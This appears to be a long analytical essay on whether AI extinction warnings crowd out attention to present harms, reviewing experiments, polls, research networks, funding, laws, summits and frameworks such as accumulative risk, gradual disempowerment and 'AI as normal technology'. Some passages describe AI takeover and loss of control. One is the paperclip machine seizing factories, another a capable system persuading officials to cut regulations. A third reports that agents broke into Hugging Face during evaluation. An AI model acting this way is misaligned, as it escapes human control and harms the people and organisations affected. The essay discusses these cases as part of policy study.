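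Brennan objects to treating the seven ideologies as one. Plenty of effective altruists fear AI without wanting to settle the galaxy, and many donate money for malaria nets. Large funders in the movement support both causes that help people now and causes that might help people later. Torres also criticises some repellent thought experiments, such as torturing one person to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that academic ethics is full of such puzzles, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone has acted on these.

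Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years. Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes extinction. If this were the largest extinction risk, longtermists might have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. They don't campaign for one because they think other dangers are greater.

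This goes a little too far, because values affect the choice as well. In the invented example of building superintelligence now or waiting 50 years, the person-affecting and impersonal views led to different answers from the same facts. Gebru and Torres are entitled to attack longtermists' values, but they would do better to attack them directly than to attack the values' origins, since a claim can have a disgraceful history and still be true. If a plan for the future treats people with disabilities as a defect to remove, that is a sufficient objection, whether or not Huxley ever wrote about the idea.

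The label is also a poor way to predict which policies someone supports. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Torres has also called for slowing or ending technological innovation in general. Brennan replies that half of all children used to die before the age of 15, and that premature babies depend on machines.

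Gebru and Torres's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains that engineers test a product by deciding what it is for and then checking that it does this safely, which nobody can do for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks. Developers can reply that they test general models on large samples of tasks, but a sample may miss the dangerous case, as people who fear losing control of AI have argued for years.

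### How likely must a disaster be?

Price's answer to *Nature* starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" to make the rule as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and they argued for hours against launching. Officials at NASA, the US space agency, were appalled by the advice, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about one in 100.

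Price also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one patient with a heart attack is far worse than wasting an hour on someone with indigestion. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Where one mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal. So people who dismiss existential risk from AI have to be extremely sure they are right, and Price doubts that the editors of a journal had the expertise to be that sure when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed with them.

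A small formula shows how the bar depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the number of lives it would take and *r* the chance that our effort would avert it. Let *C* be the number of lives that the same effort could save elsewhere. The effort is worth making if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a serious study of AI risk costs as much as saving 800 people and has a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. The study would save more lives on average than spending the money on those 800 people if the probability of the disaster is above 800 / (0.1 × 8,000,000,000), or one in a million. It would take remarkable confidence to put the probability lower than that.

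But the more harm an action would do, the more likely the disaster must be to justify it. If a long halt to AI development had a 10% chance of averting the disaster, but delayed medical advances that would have saved 8 million people, the disaster would need to have at least a one in 100 chance of happening to justify the halt. Someone could consistently think the danger justifies research but not a halt. Price defends studying the danger and takes no position on how dangerous AI is.

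Price is less careful when he asks what level of risk would be acceptable. Commercial aviation has perhaps one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit for technology that threatens the species. If a serious accident kills 150 people, that is 0.000015 expected deaths per flight. To keep the expected deaths equally low for AI, which could kill 8 billion people, the risk of extinction would have to be about two in a quadrillion. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. Any usable standard has to take the benefits into account, as airlines and their passengers do.

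The same difficulty arises in Pascal's mugging, since a big enough threat could justify anything. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This distinguishes AI from the mugger's promise only if the people making these claims are credible. Price says we should listen to experts and admits that major figures are on both sides, but he thinks the unequal burden of proof still favours taking the warnings seriously. This seems right for deciding whether to investigate, because investigating is how we find out which experts are mistaken.

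A defender of *Nature* could accept all of this and still think that present harms should come first. In an earlier version of the reply, Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also connected the two, saying that if addictive software contributes to a mental health crisis, society will be worse at handling every other threat. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued for discussing both kinds of danger. By 2024, Price had conceded that time and money are limited and that people have to make choices.

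That concession matters because Price's principle works best when attending to a risk uses few resources. An electrocardiogram costs little, so doctors give one to nearly everybody with chest pain, but they don't open every patient's chest. If the critics are right about distraction, the losses from a public campaign about extinction go well beyond the salaries of the people who run it. If the campaign caused a parliament to drop a law that would have saved 80,000 people, *C* would be at least 80,000. With the same 10% chance of averting the disaster, the bar would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000.

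## What studies show about extinction fears crowding out present harms, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have collected good evidence on whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms, but weaker evidence on whether the warnings divert researchers, money and lawmakers' time from those harms.

### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person took part in only one of three studies. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

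In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in tone or political slant from affecting the groups' reactions.

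Participants then rated various harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause the harm, or to be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the harm is to happen within ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant the harm would be if it did happen.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added the other two measures in Study 2. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

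| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
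| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if all the effects were zero, they could expect three or four results to fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this.

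As expected, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose instead, although only one of the increases was statistically significant.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which was highly significant before the correction and narrowly missed the usual threshold after it. This drop can fairly be cited as evidence that extinction fears distract from present harms. But Study 3 had more participants and did not find the drop again. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. Study 3 was not an exact repeat, since half the participants in Study 2 were British and each Study 2 participant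 rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of every statement. A real effect among Britons therefore remains possible.

Even the Study 2 result doesn't clearly mean that people cared less. The same headlines seemed to raise people's ratings of how likely immediate harms were by 0.36 points. Someone who had rated a harm 7 for both likelihood and impact would now rate it 7.36 for likelihood and 6.58 for impact. The product of the two ratings, a crude expected value, would fall only from 49 to about 48.

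In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. The similar impact ratings probably reflect the limits of the scale, since few people think biased software would be as bad as the end of humanity. Someone who rates mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher.

### What the ratings leave out

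The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines. Many critics worry instead about ministry budgets, research careers and time in parliament, which the experiments did not measure. A participant can give every harm a 10, but a minister who works on one bill all afternoon can't use that time for another. Hoes drew a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

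*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open whether institutions, funding and regulators are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

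Google search data cover months rather than minutes. Search interest in extinction from AI jumped in spring 2023, after GPT-4 and the open letters. Later that year, searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies) higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the jump. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation.

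ChatGPT had made people curious about everything related to AI, so the rises prove little by themselves. A statistical model that allows for general interest in AI gives mixed results. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction increases searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased software, by 0.3. It slightly reduces searches for "AI ethics" and reduces those for copyright by 0.3. Most of the other effects can't be distinguished from zero. The copyright figure is the clearest sign of displacement, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model also assumes that only interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is probably false.

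The controversy over the extinction warnings drew attention to their critics. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time the warnings dominated the news. Reporters covering an alarming claim tend to look for someone who disputes it.

Another reason to doubt that extinction warnings distract from present harms is that they may not move the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to campaign on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect human extinction to their own lives. If they were right in November 2025, the warnings had not produced a mass movement that could take volunteers away from other causes. But the public has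 become more alarmed since then.

### Worried, or worried most

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it reported that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines those who were very or somewhat concerned.

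The wording makes it easy to say yes, because a person who puts the chance at one in 1,000 could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" do this. The poll shows that most Americans don't dismiss the danger, but they may not expect it.

The same poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the bigger worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Reporters could accurately use the survival question to write that Americans fear AI will wipe them out, or use this one to write that Americans are more afraid of people misusing AI. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 40% of Americans had that concern but did not pick autonomous agents as the bigger worry.

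The difference between asking whether people worry and asking what they worry about most matters for the distraction argument. Suppose 100 people each rate their worry about jobs at 8 out of 10 and about extinction at 3. After a frightening incident, they still rate jobs at 8 but extinction at 9. If a pollster asks for their single greatest worry, the share who name jobs drops from 100% to zero, even though nobody rates jobs as less worrying than before. A question that allows only one answer will seem to show crowding out when a new fear overtakes an old one, even if the old fear is as strong as ever.

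Unlike forced choices, ratings can't show which worry people would put first. They are a better guide to whether voters still care about present harms, but a poor guide to what a politician will do when there is time for only one bill.

Another poll shows that the worries overlap. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September, and 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in the United States, while 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center also asked how important various goals should be to the US government. About 8 in 10 said "extremely" or "very" important for keeping AI under human control, and about as many said so for protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If 80% chose each, at least 60% must have chosen both. Only about half gave the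 same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI that used random samples. All five found more negative than positive views, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, with no middle answer, and 55% said more harm and 34% more good. Because the options differed, the gap between Pew's 9% and Quinnipiac's 34% doesn't show that enthusiasm grew. Pew's own trend is safer to use because its answer options stayed the same, though Pew changed the introduction to the question. Concerned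 people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026.

American polls suggest that fear of extinction and concern about present harms occur in the same people, which is evidence against one replacing the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals are also the group one would expect to care most about discrimination and the environment. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov surveys people who have signed up for its panel, a method that Roser excluded as prone to bias, so the changes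 over time deserve more trust than the exact levels.

People can also fear AI and still want it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were hopeful about science but feared for jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

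Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western ones (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew, which also surveyed 37 countries, asked about more specific effects and found people pessimistic about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These results are compatible, since someone may expect AI to be good on the whole and still expect it to put a neighbour out of work.

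### Researchers and their funders

If the distraction argument is right, researchers and grants should be moving from bias to superintelligence. The largest relevant study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), measured who works with whom, not this shift. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of AI safety, such as "loss of control", and 102 typical of AI ethics. After a language model discarded false matches, 6,442 papers remained, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

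Roytburg and Miller then linked researchers who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, either safety or ethics. Random pairing would have put the figure at around half, because the two groups are of similar size. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

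The separation is real, but some of the paper's stronger claims go beyond its data. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths across the divide. When the field labels are shuffled, the same authors still lie on 52.9%, so most of the concentration is a normal feature of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people link many of the others. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. A keyword in an abstract doesn't prove serious interest, but the overlap suggests that the two groups read at least some of each other's work.

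A divide between safety research and research on present harms does not show that one is drawing researchers from the other, since two fields can have little contact while both grow. To test the distraction argument, someone would have to follow individual researchers and ask what those who moved into safety would otherwise have studied. Roytburg and Miller say they do not try to settle the question. The nearly equal numbers of papers at least show that research on present harms had not withered by 2025.

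There is less evidence on funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, a rise from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

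These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding after the warnings of spring 2023, but they show little else. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have begun before the warnings, and a few grants from 2023 can't show what happened over the next three years. Ford funds work on social justice and was never likely to switch to superintelligence, so donors and universities with no settled view would be a better test of whether money was diverted. Nobody seems to have counted their grants.

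### Laws and summits

Rules on present harms multiplied in 2023, the same year that warnings of extinction became famous. Legislators have limited time, so the argument that these warnings distract from present harms should be strongest for them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress introduced 88 bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Bills on other subjects would have fallen below the 2022 total only if at least 94 of the 181, more than half, had been about extinction. The American states passed 14 AI laws in 2023. Six states limited the use of AI in profiling people, and three dealt with AI-generated content and deepfakes in political advertising.

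Hatz and colleagues also surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 500 in May and June 2023, when the statement on extinction was in the news. Most officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Support for regulating AI rose between the surveys, especially among Republicans, and majorities favoured rules on privacy and on making AI systems safe and fair. ChatGPT's release may explain all of this, so the surveys don't show that extinction warnings helped, but they make it hard to argue that the warnings removed present harms from the agenda.

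President Biden's executive order of October 2023 similarly set safety rules for the most powerful models while also dealing with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which was a loss for supporters of both causes. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for debunking AI hype, used to believe the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's lobbying, even though they generally refuse to cooperate.

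The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, covers both kinds of danger in one law. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for AI used in hiring, credit and policing. During the negotiations, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. The Act identifies the largest of these partly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and their makers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's 2025 code of practice includes loss of control among these risks.

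The new duties did not replace the older ones. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, in some cases until December 2027, while the duties for general-purpose models were already in force. It cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on European companies and did not mention extinction, though a critic could say that action on present harms was again being put off.

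The early international summits give the critics better evidence. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered matters related to existential risk, and the fourth covered everything from democracy to fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies and governments do their part. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the suspicion that they won't, citing Thorstad's charge that political leaders use talk of existential risk to hide their failure to deal with present problems.

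Later hosts chose broader agendas. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the programme covered jobs, culture, AI in the public interest, trust and global governance. President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the others included skills, social inclusion, science and economic development.

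Extinction took up most of the discussion of risk at Bletchley but had lost that place by the Paris summit 15 months later. Some of the attention moved to jobs and inclusion, but much of it moved to investment and growth. A campaigner against biased hiring software who was annoyed by Bletchley had at least as much reason to be annoyed by Paris. If attention at summits is limited, people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms may both lose more of it to the hope of economic gain than to each other.

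Britain provides the clearest example of an official body that dropped one kind of present harm, though it kept others. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. It was to concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but also on fraud and child abuse, which are present harms.

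### Each version of the argument against the evidence

| What extinction warnings are said to take away | Evidence against | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Ratings of immediate harm did not reliably fall in the experiments; most Americans want the government both to protect workers and to keep AI under control | The drop of 0.42 in Study 2; fewer searches for copyright in one model |
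| Researchers | Safety and ethics papers are about equally common | None direct; the fields are separate, but nobody has tracked who moved |
| Money | Ford's grants for work on present harms grew in 2023 | None direct; the figures cover few donors and stop in 2023 |
| Lawmakers' time | State laws of 2023, Biden's order, the EU AI Act | The programme at Bletchley Park; the British institute's decision on bias |
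| Companies' accountability | Most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies and want independent standards | None direct |

The last row concerns Gebru and colleagues' worry that people who see AI as an agent with its own plans will forget who built it. Quinnipiac's poll is some evidence against this. The Americans who were so worried about human survival still held the builders responsible. Only 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. We can't know from a poll whether they would have been harsher if nobody had mentioned rogue machines.

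One complaint is that rules against one danger may hinder work on another, as when a ban on open models stops outsiders from checking them for bias. Counting bills or grants can't test this. As a compromise, the EU AI Act excuses the makers of freely available models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Researchers can still download and test most models, but the conflict remains for the few that are both the most dangerous and the most widely used.

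## Views that reject the division between present and future harm, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 on, some writers argued that present harms and existential risk are not separate problems, or at least that no one has to choose between them. They agreed on little else. Some thought present harms could grow into a catastrophe, while others doubted that AI would escape human control but recommended defences that would help if it did.

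### How present harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two routes to catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, one abrupt event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, as in Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine that takes over the world's factories. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until even a modest shock can have the same result. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

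Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040 and called "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI assistants and fake videos feed people propaganda that fits their prejudices, until they can hardly agree on what has happened.
2. Criminals break into household devices such as fridges, at first to steal identities. Later they link the devices into networks that can attack power grids.
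3. Governments watch their citizens more closely. When citizens resist, governments watch them more closely still, and people stop saying what they think.
4. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it.
5. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. Markets crash, and people riot.
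6. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

No single harm on this list would end civilisation, so the risk depends largely on whether the harms make each other worse. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a shock it can't survive, or about 2% over 20 years. If each of the five harms adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 0.6% a year and about 11% over 20 years. But if each harm doubles the chance, because a distrustful public also copes worse with blackouts and unemployment, it rises to 3.2% a year and about 48% over 20 years. The accumulative hypothesis depends on something like this doubling. Nobody has measured whether it happens, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to find out.

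Historians might object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as people saw when Covid-19 spread from one region to every economy. But the vaccines spread through the same connections. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, so the scenario is more convincing as a disaster than as an existential catastrophe.

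Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in each sector watch for harms that build up and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A bank supervisor who noticed a surge in cloned voices, for instance, would warn the people who run elections and power grids. A central body would separately oversee the most advanced AI. Many people who work on present harms would then also be working on existential risk. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, so helping the people they hurt would need a different justification.

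### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower catastrophe that could happen without a cyberattack or a rogue machine. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies sell coffee to people who can pay for it, and those people can pay because other companies need their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

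If AI can do people's work, institutions have less reason to look after them. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to rivals that don't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers falls behind countries that replace them. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner wants, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike soon costs it so much that ministers have to negotiate. If AI companies instead pay nearly all the taxes and wages bring in only 5%, ministers can wait until the strikers give up. If machines also do the policing, ministers needn't worry that the police will join the strike.

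People would presumably try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy in one part of society can cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might even grow richer for a long time while their influence shrinks, which would make the change hard to campaign against. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities.

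Jedlička (2026), a philosopher in Prague, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that their feedback loops only make matters worse. For example, in the perfect storm, resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance. Real people also organise and change laws. If protest and regulation reversed two of the five doublings in the calculation above, the 20-year chance of collapse would fall from 48% to about 15%.

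This is a good objection to treating either story as a forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. The objection isn't entirely reassuring, however. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, fear of losing all influence to machines might lead to violent conflict long before the machines could take it.

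Rentier states also provide mixed evidence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Democratic habits can evidently survive a change in the source of a state's revenue, at least in a country that still taxes wages heavily. No state has yet tried to do without its people's work entirely.

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring how much influence humans are losing. They want statisticians to record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much popular culture still comes from humans. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the loss. A government that took their argument seriously would treat mass unemployment as a threat to democracy as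 well as to incomes.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate species that will either save or destroy us. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" even though both transformed society. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

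Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating the stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers *invent* a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, which the two call *innovation*. Individuals and firms then *adopt* the products, and use gradually spreads through the economy as organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full effects to take decades, however quickly researchers invent new methods.

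Slow adoption limits harm because people can find a system's faults before they depend on it everywhere. One of the essay's examples, a tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that tries such a tool on one ward can discover that it misses cases before other wards rely on it. Slow adoption also gives workers time to retrain. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

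This reasoning applies to accidents and unemployment but not to attacks, because a hacker does not need a committee's approval to use a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They prefer to counter misuse through *resilience* (the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it) rather than *nonproliferation* (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands).

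They give several reasons for putting resilience first. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep the capabilities scarce would have to restrict those models, then ordinary online access, and perhaps the movements of researchers. The burden would fall mainly on people who had done nothing wrong, and one cheaper training method could still defeat these restrictions. Better defences work wherever an attack comes from. After the first internet worms, for example, programmers made software safer without rationing computers, by paying people who reported flaws and by fixing bugs faster.

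Kapoor and Narayanan would pay for AI-assisted security tests at hospitals, schools and power companies that can't afford their own. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs supplies and equipment. Narayanan's slides on the World Bank's website, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks, and regret not having made this clearer. The policy therefore deals with present and future harm together, and unlike a ban, it can begin before people agree on the probability of extinction.

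But delay and resilience are less opposed than this suggests. Suppose a new model can break into 1,000 hospitals, and security teams can fix 100 a month. If its maker holds it back for six months, 600 hospitals will be safe when criminals get a similar model. If nobody repairs anything, the delay only postpones the attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some restrictions can give defenders more time. They make a stronger case that governments often restrict companies because this is easier than repairing thousands of neglected computer systems.

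### Would capable AI wait?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious ones, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their institutions. The paper considers AI companies, governments and armies the most important users. AI companies can use a new model for research as soon as they have built it. If that research produces a much more capable system, the system might help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut regulations.

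AI agents can also harm organizations that never adopted them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that stronger defences, which they recommend, might have kept the agents out. But anyone who relies on slow adoption for time to prepare still has to explain what happens when an agent acts before customers have decided whether to use it.

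*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to the word "normal". Even if AI spreads slowly, it may change human life more than any earlier technology, because it replaces thinking as well as physical labor. The paper also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who use it. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one machine as stronger than any machine alone. By about 2013, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case, in which speed matters most, and think human performance in many other areas is already close to the best possible. But speed was not what limited people in predicting the shapes of proteins, where they had reached about 40% accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%.

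By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had moved some way towards their critics' position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They chart the positions on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

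| | Pays little attention to bottlenecks | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Many heads of AI companies, and critics who mainly want to slow AI's progress | Kapoor and colleagues, who want to reform institutions so that they can cope |
| **Gives AI's potential less weight** | No group named | People who want AI to fit existing professions and rules |

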